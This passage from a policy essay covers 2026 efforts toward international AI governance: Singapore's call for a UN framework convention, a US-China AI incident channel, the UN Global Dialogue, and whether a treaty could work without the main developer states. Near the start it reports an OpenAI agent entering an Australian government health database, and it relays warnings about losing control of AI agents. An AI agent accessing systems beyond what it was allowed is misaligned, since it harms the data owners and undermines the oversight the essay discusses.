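At the General Assembly later that month, speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 speeches, compared with five speeches four years earlier. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI, chaired by France's foreign minister. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed that day that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

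Singapore made the most concrete proposal. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for a UN framework convention on AI safety. Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) reports that he thought it was too late to ask for a pause but believed new institutions could still set safeguards and standards. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) adds that he wanted common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international body.

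Balakrishnan gave his reasons at an event in New York. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that he named three risks: people could lose control of AI agents, criminals or terrorists could use AI to do harm, and fake images and videos could destroy public trust. He said anyone who claims complete control of an AI's "kill switch" is fooling you. But he opposed halting development, and compared AI to a fast car that needs brakes, seat belts and rules of the road.

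Balakrishnan's position is close to Ravindran's. Both want AI to spread, mention biological and chemical weapons, and think national action is not enough. Balakrishnan is more worried about loss of control and much clearer about the form of agreement he wants. He chose the UN because countries of different sizes and technical abilities can take part there, which would avoid the weakness of the Council of Europe's convention.

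After President Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round planned for November, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the same account from the Chinese side. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

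Such a channel could help in a crisis. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing could ask whether it was an accident before deciding how to respond. But the channel sets no rules for developers, and Australia, whose database an agent had just entered, is not part of it. Four days before the announcement, Guterres had given his last address to the General Assembly as Secretary-General. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) observed that major powers were increasingly bypassing the UN.

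The second Global Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, appointed in October, are the UN ambassadors of South Korea, which has a national AI law, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because, besides running the meeting, they must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will inform a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the Panel and the Dialogue.

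Common understandings would still fall far short of minimum rules. The General Assembly has approved only this one further meeting, although the Panel's members serve three-year terms. Governments will have to decide whether to continue the forum while they discuss what it should do.

### An agreement without the main developers

A serious objection to Ravindran's argument is that the states whose companies build the most capable AI may stay out of an agreement. If the United States refused to join and China joined only on easy terms, the agreement would bind mainly countries like Chad and the Maldives. They would take on legal duties that did not apply to the companies they wanted protection from.

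The objection is weakest for ordinary products, because buyers have power if they act together. In an invented example, an AI company makes a profit of $100,000 a year in each of 40 small countries, and proper safety tests would cost it $1.5 million a year regardless of how many countries require them. If one country demands the tests, the company will leave that market and lose only $100,000 a year. If 20 countries demand them, leaving would cost it $2 million a year, so it will pay for the tests.

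The company could also try to divide the buyers by offering six of the 20 a discount to drop their demand. The other 14 would be worth only $1.4 million, so it could afford to abandon them. A treaty would help even if no developer's government signed it, because it would bind the countries that need protection and so stop the six from accepting the discount.

Small countries would still be in a weak position if the American government opposed them. An agreement among buyers can't force a seller to supply them, and the June order against Anthropic showed how quickly Washington can cut off foreign customers. A buyers' agreement would be much stronger with the EU or India in it, because a company would lose far more by leaving those markets. India's caution therefore hurts the countries that Ravindran wants to protect.

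Standards can also spread through trade to countries that never signed an agreement. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide, partly because one system is simpler to run than several. Language tests done for one country could spread to its neighbours in the same way. But companies can also delay a product or make a separate version for the strict market, as AI releases in Europe have shown.

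Some standards may come from within the United States, whatever the federal government's position on global rules. California already requires large developers to report serious incidents, and it has coordinated with New York on what counts as one, according to Tanner and colleagues. Under an international agreement, companies could submit the same reports in the same format. This would add little work for them, and foreign governments would learn of accidents they now hear about late or not at all.

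Willing states could also start without the others and hope that they join later. Both treaties that Balakrishnan cited as models have lacked full American support. The United States never ratified the law of the sea convention, but it follows most of the rules because its navy and merchants benefit from them. It has left the Paris climate agreement twice, and its absence there does more damage because other countries cannot cut American emissions.

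A rule that sellers must disclose test results is more like the law of the sea, because companies that want the customers would have a reason to follow it. A limit on dangerous training is more like climate policy, but harder, since a single developer outside the agreement could build the model that everyone else had promised not to build. The objection therefore holds for the weapons premise, and the talks between Washington and Beijing matter more than any agreement the other 191 UN members could sign without them.

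Starting with willing states would at least save time. Governments took nine years to negotiate the law of the sea convention and another twelve to bring it into force. At that pace, if talks on an AI treaty began in New York in May 2027, the treaty would enter into force in 2048.
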